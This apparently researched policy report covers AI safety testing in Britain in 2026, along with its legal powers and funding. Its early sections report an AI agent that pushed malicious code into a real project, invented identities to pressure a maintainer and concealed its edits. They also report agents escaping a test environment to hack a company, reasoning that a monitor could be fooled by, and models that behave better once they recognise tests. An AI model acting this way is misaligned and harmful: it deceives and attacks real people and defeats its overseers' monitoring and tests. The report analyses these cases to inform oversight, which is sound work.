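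On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the runs within about an hour and then reviewed all 122. In ten of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it admitted that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on human vigilance. AISI has since restricted internet access and begun to introduce real-time monitoring of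 tests.

The faulty instructions do not fully explain this behavior, because some agents did the same even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI had given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of their sandbox.

A small sample with no unsanctioned actions also proves little. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Five other models took none in 44 runs, but each had only about nine. Nine runs without unsanctioned action leave an upper limit of 28% on a model's true rate, so AISI could not tell from this test whether any one of the five was less likely than Mythos 5 to act this way. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

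Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it may have attacked only because it took them for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. Agents on long tasks work from summaries of their earlier work. The AISI team took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

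Once the team had added about four pieces of the extra information, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 pieces, it continued the attack in every run the team observed. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model stopped in 22 of 25 runs and attacked in the other three. The explicit prohibition worked much better than facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion, but it did not work reliably.

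Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who had only questioned these models about right and wrong would have judged them too favorably. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the exact question. When the team asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models.

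Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated. For example, it inferred from a file intended for AI coding tools that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers use such tools. The team calls this motivated reasoning. Such reasoning makes monitoring harder, because a monitor may accept a plausible excuse. Anthropic had earlier concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed similar behaviour by Mythos 5 for this reason.

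Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October, the same day as AISI's findings, and confirmed the nine runs out of 43. In it, Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). Such a frank description of the company's own product makes it difficult to dismiss the incident as a fault in AISI's set-up alone.

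Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of tests. AISI's researchers think awareness may partly explain the good record of Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote more often that someone might be evaluating its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. The cause of the improvement matters to anyone deciding whether to release a model, because better training should also improve its behaviour in real use, while awareness of tests might not.

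### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors wrote in a four-page letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as The Straits Times reported. Their point was that nobody has good grounds for expecting the techniques to work on such systems, not that the techniques will fail. This lack of evidence is to be expected if tests can't yet provide assurance even for today's models.

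Companies increasingly use their models to develop the next ones, and the directors also wrote in the letter that the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". If models improve faster, test results will go out of date sooner and evaluators will have less time to understand each new model. A model that helps to build its successor could also pass on its faults or sabotage the work, which is why AISI tests specifically for sabotage of safety research.

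The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could on the current course advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day and gave a more dramatic warning that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, although he also said he did not wish to be alarmist.

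The letter is best read as expert judgement. AISI has better access to new models than almost anyone outside the companies, which gives its judgement some weight, but it also benefits as an institution when ministers take its subject seriously. The monitoring results it published on 2 December support its claim about the limits of current methods. Neither those results nor any other test of a finished model could settle how soon AI systems might improve themselves without people.

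### What a test result can support

Defenders of testing can accept these limits and still point to its results. The July incident revealed behaviour that AISI had not anticipated, and both AISI and Anthropic investigated it within three months. Tests have also helped with safeguards. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time AISI's specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable in some way. Developers can act on such findings without knowing a model's exact failure rate.

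A bad result also keeps most of its value as evidence when the test is imperfect. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. That seems right, since Mythos 5 made the same claim while acting against real people. In September 2026 Anthropic described four other incidents in cyber evaluations that pointed to the same danger. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that an earlier scan had flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

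Tests can also support limited comparisons between models. Of the ten July runs with unsanctioned action, nine were by Mythos 5 and one was by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs. If the two models had been equally prone to such behaviour and the runs independent, there would have been only about a 2% chance of Mythos 5 accounting for at least nine of the ten. This is fair evidence that the models differ, though the agents' reuse of each other's accounts weakens it somewhat. AISI has since found that GPT-6 Astra attempts unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

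A comparison between two models is less reliable when one recognises tests more readily than the other. If a new model scores better on a behaviour test than an old one but is also more aware of being tested, the improvement may come from better behaviour or from that awareness. Rankings of ability are less affected, as long as the models are trying, so a government can be more confident that one model is better at hacking than that it is better behaved.

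A minister can use test results to warn hospitals and power companies, to ask a developer to fix a fault, or to decide which of two models needs closer supervision. They would not justify telling the public that a model will not misbehave. Evaluators who find nothing wrong should report how many runs they did, under what conditions, and how high a failure rate they could have missed.

Tests would justify more confidence if the newest models could not tell them from real use, with scores close to 0.5 on Li and colleagues' measure even after researchers had looked for the best questions for each model. More confidence would also be justified if evaluators published the failure rates they expected before each model's release, and those rates matched the ones developers reported from monitored use for several models in a row.

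Auditing games could also provide direct evidence of how well testers find faults. If one team planted hidden faults in 60 models and another team, without knowing which models had them, found all 60 and raised few false alarms, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the second team's miss rate at about 5%, at least for faults of that kind. Better methods of reading a model's internal activity would make testers less dependent on its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found that simple versions of these methods could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it covered, but its threshold for success was a score of only 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5.

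Evidence could also reduce confidence in testing. If a model passed realistic tests without any sign that it recognised them as tests, and then caused a serious incident in ordinary work, evaluators would have to conclude that even their best tests were missing something important.

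## Whether a research institute can do its job without legal powers

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it can test one before release only if the developer agrees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only new legislation could change this. For most of AISI's first three years, the leading developers usually agreed. In September 2026, the US government asked two of them not to give AISI access to their new models until US agencies had reviewed them.

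### What companies agree to and what they can refuse

The arrangement dates from 2023, when AI companies promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models and agreed at the Bletchley summit to testing before release. These promises are voluntary, so with each new model the company decides whether AISI gets access, how many days the testers have, whether the safeguards are off, whether anyone may fine-tune the model and what to do about the results. AISI often has to work without being allowed to fine-tune.

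MPs were already worried in 2024 by suggestions that AISI was not getting the access that companies had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly. They asked the government to name the models AISI had tested and those it had been unable to get, and to say whether any developer had declined to make a change. AISI's recent cyber reports name the models, but a list of refusals would be better evidence of how well voluntary access works.

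By 2026 ministers could point to a good record. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling the House of Lords that AISI had been able to test Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two Anthropic models then unavailable anywhere in the world. In another debate recorded by Westminster Brief, a minister described AISI as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment. "Engaged" could mean anything from a full set of tests to a meeting.

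### The case for staying voluntary

AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 10 November 2026, and OpenAI launched it a week later. A legal demand made at the start of that week would probably not have been settled before the launch, because officials would have had to establish that the law covered the model and specify what they wanted, and OpenAI could have objected.

Testers also need help that is hard to compel. They want to know which settings bring out a model's best performance, how its safeguards work and what the company's own staff have already found. A company that fears a fine has reason to have its lawyers review every answer. It might also satisfy a badly written access law by providing only the public version of the model, with all its safeguards on. The model's refusals would hide much of what AISI wanted to measure.

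There is some evidence that this cooperation can continue after bad news. Anthropic publicly criticised Mythos 5 for its attack during AISI's July test, and AISI later had a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 to test. But AISI's own mistakes had contributed to the incident, so both organisations had reason to be frank about it. A finding that cost a developer months of sales would test its goodwill more.

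The last argument is that regulatory work would make it harder to recruit staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government for less than private companies pay. Many researchers will accept lower pay for early access to the newest models and freedom to publish, but fewer would accept it for checking compliance and preparing evidence for court. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wants AISI to become an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. It would develop the science of testing, promote international standards and support outside assessors, but not regulate.

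### The case for legal powers

A developer that expects a good result has little to lose by giving AISI access, while one with something to hide can say that its launch schedule is too tight. If AISI sees only what companies choose to show it, its results will make the industry look more careful than it is. Outsiders can't correct for this, because when no result is published, they can't tell whether AISI never asked, the company refused or the findings are secret.

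American campaigners have made a similar argument to Congress. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other groups said that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by government and mandatory, independent audits of advanced models.

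*AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes one of several incidents that summer, in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and tried to conceal what they had done. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

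The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for legal powers, mainly to regulate how developers contain their models and to require them to report incidents quickly. A power to test models before release would have been less relevant, because the incident happened during the company's own testing and an AISI evaluation shortly before launch could have come too late to prevent it.

Companies can also limit what evaluators publish. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces an exchange of 30 November in which Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, told the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but readers can't judge them, and an evaluator who works by permission can't easily overrule a company that removes too much.

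### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

The US government was controlling access to new American models months before this affected AISI. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 available only to a group of American organisations and did not give it to AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

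On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports the administration's explanation that it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report the next day.

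On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted the change as a softer American position on international safety work. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. For Mythos 5.1 it must have been longer, because Anthropic had already withheld that model when the first report appeared. Even 17 days is more than twice as long as AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. Unless a developer postpones its release, a delay that long means the model is tested only after the public has it.

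The episode shows that AISI can lose access even without a dispute with a developer, but it is weaker evidence for a British access law. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but this would have had no effect here because Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States. If the British and US governments gave a company contradictory instructions, it would probably obey the one with jurisdiction over its headquarters and most of its computing power.

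A British law might still have helped a little. According to Politico, Washington only made a request, and a legal duty in Britain would have given the companies a reason to refuse it, although Washington could then have issued an order. An agreement between the two governments to test new models at the same time would be more reliable, and the British and American institutes already worked this way in 2024. By mid-November 2026 AISI was again testing American models before release, but nothing in British law would prevent another interruption.

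### Ten gaps in British law

The Commons business committee opened its inquiry on 13 October, two days after the Telegraph report. *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) describes the first session, in which former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials.

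*Guardrails for growth*, the report that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November, praises AISI's work but concludes that "voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release". Nor does it guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee identified ten gaps:

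1. The UK has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. Nobody has a statutory power to obtain access to models.
3. Companies' safety claims lack independent verification.
4. There are too few controls on training, on containment and on the use of models inside a company before release.
5. Developers need not produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They need not report incidents.
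7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate means of redress, and the rules on liability are weak.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Filling the second gap would help AISI directly, because its staff would learn from incident reports which failures to test for. Several of the other gaps concern what happens after a test. Suppose AISI found that a new model could shut down a hospital's computers and the developer disagreed. AISI could warn the National Cyber Security Centre and a minister could phone the chief executive, but the government would have no clear power to stop the release.

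Researchers cannot fill the first gap. AISI's tests showed how well GPT-6.2 Astra could hack, but more tests could not show how much of that danger Britain should accept in return for the model's benefits. The committee assigns such decisions to the government, which answers to Parliament, and expects research institutions to inform them. AISI's role is therefore to advise whoever exercises the powers.

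The committee also recognised that most of the strongest models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. It therefore suggested combining targeted laws with a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention on AI safety. British law could have the most effect on companies with customers or staff in Britain, while regulating many of the others would require a convention.

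### What the government has said

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that year made a similar commitment. According to Rough, no such law had followed by October 2026. The government did take powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

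Ministers have usually preferred to regulate AI where people use it. In an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan called this the right approach for the vast majority of AI systems and described AISI's job as building the evidence. The approach suits a diagnostic tool, because a health regulator can examine how hospitals use it, but it is less suitable for an unreleased agent that hacks another company.

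The incidents of 2026 made ministers more open to new rules. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons on 7 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had reported cases of agents taking consequential actions their operators did not intend. The government also announced a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, Byrne said senior officials had admitted that the government still had not decided how or when to act.

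Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November. Two of the principles he proposed for the G20, prompt incident reporting and independent checks on developers, address gaps the committee had listed. He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. That could solve AISI's problem with time, because experts present during training would not have to wait for a nearly finished model. But experts invited by a company would depend on its goodwill as much as AISI does, and may find it harder to criticise people they see every day. Burnham presented the principles as the start of an international conversation and did not announce a bill. Governments normally have two months to reply to a select committee, so a full response is due in January 2027.

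The last Conservative government set conditions for legislating, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes: existing protections had to be inadequate, a targeted remedy had to be available, ministers had to doubt that all the relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and existing legal powers had to be insufficient. Labour is not bound by these conditions, but they are reasonable, and by late 2026 most of them seemed to be met. AISI's directors had warned of significant limitations in current safety techniques, the White House had interrupted voluntary access, and the committee had listed the missing powers. The remaining difficulty is designing a remedy that would work on companies based abroad.

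### What the EU can demand

The EU has many of the powers that Britain lacks. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can require the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can demand access to the model through an API (the interface through which software sends requests to a model) or by other technical means, including source code. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

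A developer that refuses access may be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The risk of a fine is a much stronger reason to cooperate than AISI can offer, although a company might still prefer to keep a model out of Europe.

Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Four months of enforcement is too short to tell whether the powers produce better evidence than AISI gets by asking. The Act also applies only to models that developers place on the European market. It would probably not cover a model available only to selected American organisations, so in the case of Mythos 5.1, European officials might have been no better placed than AISI was in September.

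### Whether the tester should also be the regulator

Some campaigners want AISI itself to have such powers. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes turning it into a regulator that would license developers of models above certain compute thresholds and benchmarks of general intelligence. This would let the people who understand the models act on what they find, whereas a separate regulator would have to compete with AISI and the companies for a small number of specialists. The Joint Committee on Human Rights instead wants a new oversight body to regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026).

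Giving a research institute legal powers could make its research less honest. AISI has been open about mistakes in its own tests. If it had blocked a launch because of a faulty test, the developer might have sued, and AISI's lawyers would have had a reason to defend the test. Companies might also share less with the institute, as Pralle and colleagues warned about Germany's new institute.

The ABC News story compares AI testing to American car safety, where one body both tests and regulates. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs the crash tests, sets binding standards and can order recalls. But it can buy the cars it tests from a dealer, so it doesn't need a manufacturer's goodwill. AISI can test a model that is already on sale in much the same way, but it can't buy an unreleased model, and developers' candour matters most for those. The comparison therefore doesn't settle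 whether an institute needs legal powers. The AI Office's joint hacking tests with AISI in 2025 don't settle it either, because both models were open-weight and nobody had to grant access.

There is therefore a good case for keeping pre-release research separate from regulation, but separation alone would not make companies candid. Developers would treat AISI's researchers as inspectors if AISI passed everything it learned to the regulator, but if it passed on nothing, the regulator might not hear about a serious danger that AISI knew of. Parliament could require AISI to report serious dangers and refusals of access, and let it keep other technical discussions confidential.

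The regulator would then have the power to demand access when a developer turned AISI down. The law would have to define that access: a near-final version of the model, for a minimum number of days, with the safeguards switched off and, where the risk justified it, permission to fine-tune. Developers could still offer more voluntarily. The regulator would also need some technical staff of its own who could tell AISI when one of its tests was wrong.

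## What governments have committed, and how the money is paid out

It is already hard to work out how much governments spend on safety research for frontier AI models, and a regulator with its own technical staff would add to that spending. Ministers tend to announce totals, sometimes without dates, and to put money for testing AI models in the same package as money for chip design or cyber defence. Budget documents and accounts are more reliable, but they come out later and often combine an institute's spending with that of a much larger body.

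### Five ways to pay for research

The largest British sums for safety research go into the budget of the AI Security Institute (AISI), which puts its funding at £66 million a year. AISI has always belonged to a government department, so its money comes from that department's allocation, and its managers can spend it on salaries, computing or contracts. They can also move staff onto an urgent test at once, which no grant competition could do. But British departments work to annual limits and generally need the Treasury's agreement to carry unspent money into the next year.

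Open grants can fund people who would never take a government job. The funder publishes a call, reviewers rank the applications, and successful applicants sign agreements setting out the work and the payments. AISI used this method for the Alignment Project and the Systemic AI Safety Grants. It also runs the Challenge Fund, which offers £5 million in total and up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for 25 projects at the maximum. The fund's subjects include misuse, human oversight of autonomous systems and the protection of critical systems from failure. DIGIT, a technology news site, lists financial markets, healthcare and energy grids among the areas where an AI failure could cause wide disruption. A grant fund's headline figure is the most it can award, and because funders often pay in instalments,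 a fund that has awarded all its money may have paid out only part of it.

ARIA paid teams bidding for an £18 million award that it later cancelled, much as a seed fund makes small first payments to find out which ideas deserve more. The payments let ARIA change its mind at little cost, but anyone who had counted the £18 million as public spending on AI safety would have been wrong.

Some researchers need computing time more than cash. A government that owns a supercomputer can give them hours on it, and the cost then appears in the machine's budget. AISI has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with many other users. If AISI used 2% of the capacity over the machines' lifetime, its share would be worth about £30 million. Large computing projects can also run late or spend less than planned. In its 2025–26 annual report and accounts,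 DSIT (2026), AISI's parent department until this summer, attributes a £21.3 million underspend in its AI group to a supercomputer project.

The United States has a similar scheme, the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024 and gives researchers and students computing power, data and tools. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to advance a bill that would put it into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was concerned that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only inside large companies.

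Companies can also contribute model credits, which are free or prepaid use of their models. The company sets up an account with a balance, and each request reduces the balance by the normal price of the tokens (small pieces of text) that the model reads and writes. If a company gives a laboratory £10 million in credits and charges £10 per million tokens, the laboratory can process a trillion tokens. It can't use the credits to pay a biologist, buy a freezer or test another company's model.

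A pound in credits is therefore usually worth less than a pound in cash. If the company halves its prices a year later, £5 million will buy the same trillion tokens. The credits also cost the company less than their face value if it normally profits on each request. But credits are worth nearly as much as cash to a laboratory that would have bought the same model anyway.

### The British sums in order

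In April 2023 the British government made its first commitment, £100 million in what it described as initial funding for the Foundation Model Taskforce. Part of the money was for spreading the use of AI, so counting all of it as safety research would overstate the commitment.

The £5 million Challenge Fund followed early in 2025. AISI runs the fund, so the money probably comes out of AISI's own budget, and adding the fund to that budget would then count the money twice. The same problem arises with the publicly funded part of the Alignment Project.

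In June 2025 the government published its Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that AISI would get £240 million, out of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The rest of the £2 billion included up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit to support British companies, £48 million for PhD students and a large expansion of public computing. So 88% of what ministers presented as money for AI was for something other than AISI. The £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, according to Highways Magazine. (British financial years run from April to March.)

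Spread evenly, AISI's share comes to:

£240 million ÷ 4 years = £60 million a year

That matches the department's plan for the first year. In a May 2026 memorandum to Parliament on its budget request, DSIT (2026) listed £60 million for AISI's research and development in 2026–27. This was £9 million, or 13%, less than AISI's final budget for the year before, which must therefore have been £69 million. DSIT described the reduction as "in line with the Spending Review settlement". The memorandum also shows ARIA's budget rising by £36.3 million to £220 million.

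The settlement, which ministers had presented as continued investment in AISI, therefore began with a cut. If AISI received the same amount each year, inflation would also reduce its value. At 2% annual inflation, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026–27, and AI researchers' salaries may well rise faster than other prices. AISI's £60 million was less than 0.5% of the department's planned research spending of £14.1 billion.

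### From a promise to a payment

In Britain, money the government announces goes through several stages before it is spent. The Treasury agrees a multi-year settlement with each department. Each spring the department asks Parliament to approve its budget for the year, in the Main Estimate. It revises the request near the end of the year in a Supplementary Estimate. Some months later it publishes audited accounts that show the outturn, which is the amount it spent.

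The Treasury counts research and development as capital spending, along with buildings and broadband cables. Capital spending pays for things of lasting value and is budgeted separately from day-to-day spending. The 2025 Spending Review set capital budgets up to 2029–30 but day-to-day budgets only up to 2028–29. AISI's research money can therefore be planned over four years, while its department's administration budget covers three.

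For 2025–26, AISI's final research budget was £69 million, but what it actually spent is harder to establish. The main spending tables in DSIT's accounts have no separate line for AISI. They group the department's work under headings such as research councils, space, broadband and the Government Digital Service. Across the whole department, capital spending was:

£14,353.9 million spent ÷ £14,486.3 million budgeted ≈ 99%

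If AISI had underspent at the same rate, it would have spent about £68 million. That is only an estimate, because a few very large programmes account for most of the department's total, and a young institute that has trouble hiring specialists could easily have underspent by more. The accounts give more detail on what AISI did with the money than on how much it spent. By the end of the year, for example, it had more than 100 technical staff and access agreements with the main frontier developers.

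The comparison may become even harder for 2026–27, because the government announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office partway through the year and AISI's spending may appear in another department's accounts.

### The package of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI, to keep the UK "at the forefront of understanding AI capabilities and risks". Added to the £240 million from the Spending Review, this raises the total to £360 million, an increase of half. The Treasury's entry for AISI gives no years, and they make a large difference to the annual budget. If the new money covers the three years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, AISI will have:

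£60 million + (£120 million ÷ 3) = £100 million a year

If the government spends the money in two years, the figure for those years will be £120 million. AISI could then hire many more people, but it might have to let them go when the money ran out.

The £120 million was part of a much larger package. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) lists the items, and those with a stated sum add up to about £621 million. They fall into three groups:

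- Research on the safety of AI models: £120 million for AISI, or 19% of the total.
- Defence against attacks and disease, much of it using AI: £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber security, together 48%.
- Support for British industry, public services and regions: £206 million, or 33%. This includes an investment fund for companies, a chip design academy, research and procurement contracts, and money for regional mayors.

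The division is approximate. Some of the £60 million for research and procurement contracts might pay for work on safer models, and £23 million in the last group is for research on how AI will affect the economy, which many critics of frontier testing would welcome. But AISI received a fifth of the money covered by the package's "AI security" label.

By Budget day the total had grown to more than £700 million. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reports that the chancellor, John Healey, added £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to detect AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. The unit is closer to safety research than most of the package, because it will have to develop ways of monitoring agents, but its main job will be to deal with agents already in use. The Budget also included £24 million for the cyber security of hospitals, schools and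 councils.

The cyber money mostly pays for defences. The £60 million National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to protect British networks. It includes a £25 million challenge fund for AI and cyber security companies, separate from AISI's Challenge Fund. A £70 million centre will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. AISI's test results are a good argument for both projects because they showed how well new models can attack a network, but neither project will make the models themselves safer.

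### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The AI Biosecurity Lab is intended to use frontier AI to strengthen defences against biological threats, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It will first work on detecting new threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. Of the items funded, it is the easiest to mistake for safety research. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it would help to ensure that Britain "leads the world in AI safety and security".

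Both tasks would be worth doing even if no AI model could help anyone make a pathogen. Spotting an unusual virus in a hospital sample is equally useful whether the virus came from a bat, an accident or a terrorist who used a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of resilience, and it could save more lives than testing a model would. But the lab's initial programme does not include testing whether a new model gives dangerous advice or training one to refuse. AISI already does that kind of research.

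The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, with a scientific advisory committee and close links to the public health, animal health and defence laboratories. It will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Treasury and Reuters describe the companies' contribution as model credits. The Cabinet Office gives more detail. It says OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a company that builds AI models for biology, will also help, but no one has put a monetary value on their contributions.

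Up to two-thirds of the lab's £300 million is therefore assistance whose value the suppliers set themselves. Much of it should still be useful, because the lab exists to apply frontier models to biology and would otherwise have to buy access to them. The public £100 million will have to cover most of what credits can't buy, such as staff, equipment and laboratory space. The government also hopes to attract philanthropic money. If the lab can't hire enough biologists to use the models, some of the credits may go unused, and it will receive less than the announced £300 million in value.

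A separate £65 million in the biosecurity package is for better surveillance and for medical countermeasures against priority pathogens. The whole £165 million is for defence against disease, so it does not belong in a total for research on frontier models.

### Two laws in Washington

US federal programmes normally need two laws to receive money. An authorising law sets up a programme, describes its duties and states how much Congress may provide for it. An appropriations law then permits the agency to spend a sum, usually for one fiscal year, which runs from October to September. Authorisation alone provides no money, so if Congress authorises $20 million and appropriates $10 million, the agency has $10 million.

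Congress has funded CAISI, which the executive branch renamed CAISSI in September, without passing a law to establish it. The 2026 appropriations act came with a joint explanatory statement, in which the two chambers tell agencies how to divide the money. The passage on AI, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service, directs NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million of its $1.85 billion on AI research and measurement. It also provides "up to" $10 million to expand NIST's AI work through CAISI.

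"Up to" sets a maximum, whereas "no less than" sets a minimum, so NIST could spend only $6 million on CAISI and still follow the direction. The $10 million a year that the Associated Press reported for the centre may therefore be a ceiling. Agencies usually follow explanatory statements, but these have less force than the text of the law. Congress can protect funding more strongly by writing a minimum into the law. The draft 2027 bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) does this for trade enforcement, reserving at least $16.4 million of a $590 million account for cases involving China.

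The 2026 money also arrived late. According to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, the House passed the act on 8 January by 397 votes to 28, the Senate passed it a week later by 82 to 15, and the president signed it on 23 January, nearly four months into the fiscal year. When funding is late, agencies usually depend on temporary laws that continue the previous year's funding, which makes it hard to hire people for a new programme.

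The authorising bill came before the House Science Committee on 25 June 2026, and the committee approved it unanimously. It would put the centre into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032:

$20 million × 6 years = $120 million

This is twice the 2026 ceiling for each year, but Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, called it "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities. He proposed $100 million a year, or $600 million in total, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also proposed, and withdrew, removing the limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure in principle and promised to work on it before the bill went further.

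Roll Call also reports that Obernolte was working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a broader draft that would combine the centre's authorisation with rules on frontier models and a ban on many state AI laws. The broader bill could give CAISI a secure legal basis sooner, but it could also delay that, because members of Congress who agree about testing may disagree strongly about overriding their own states' laws.

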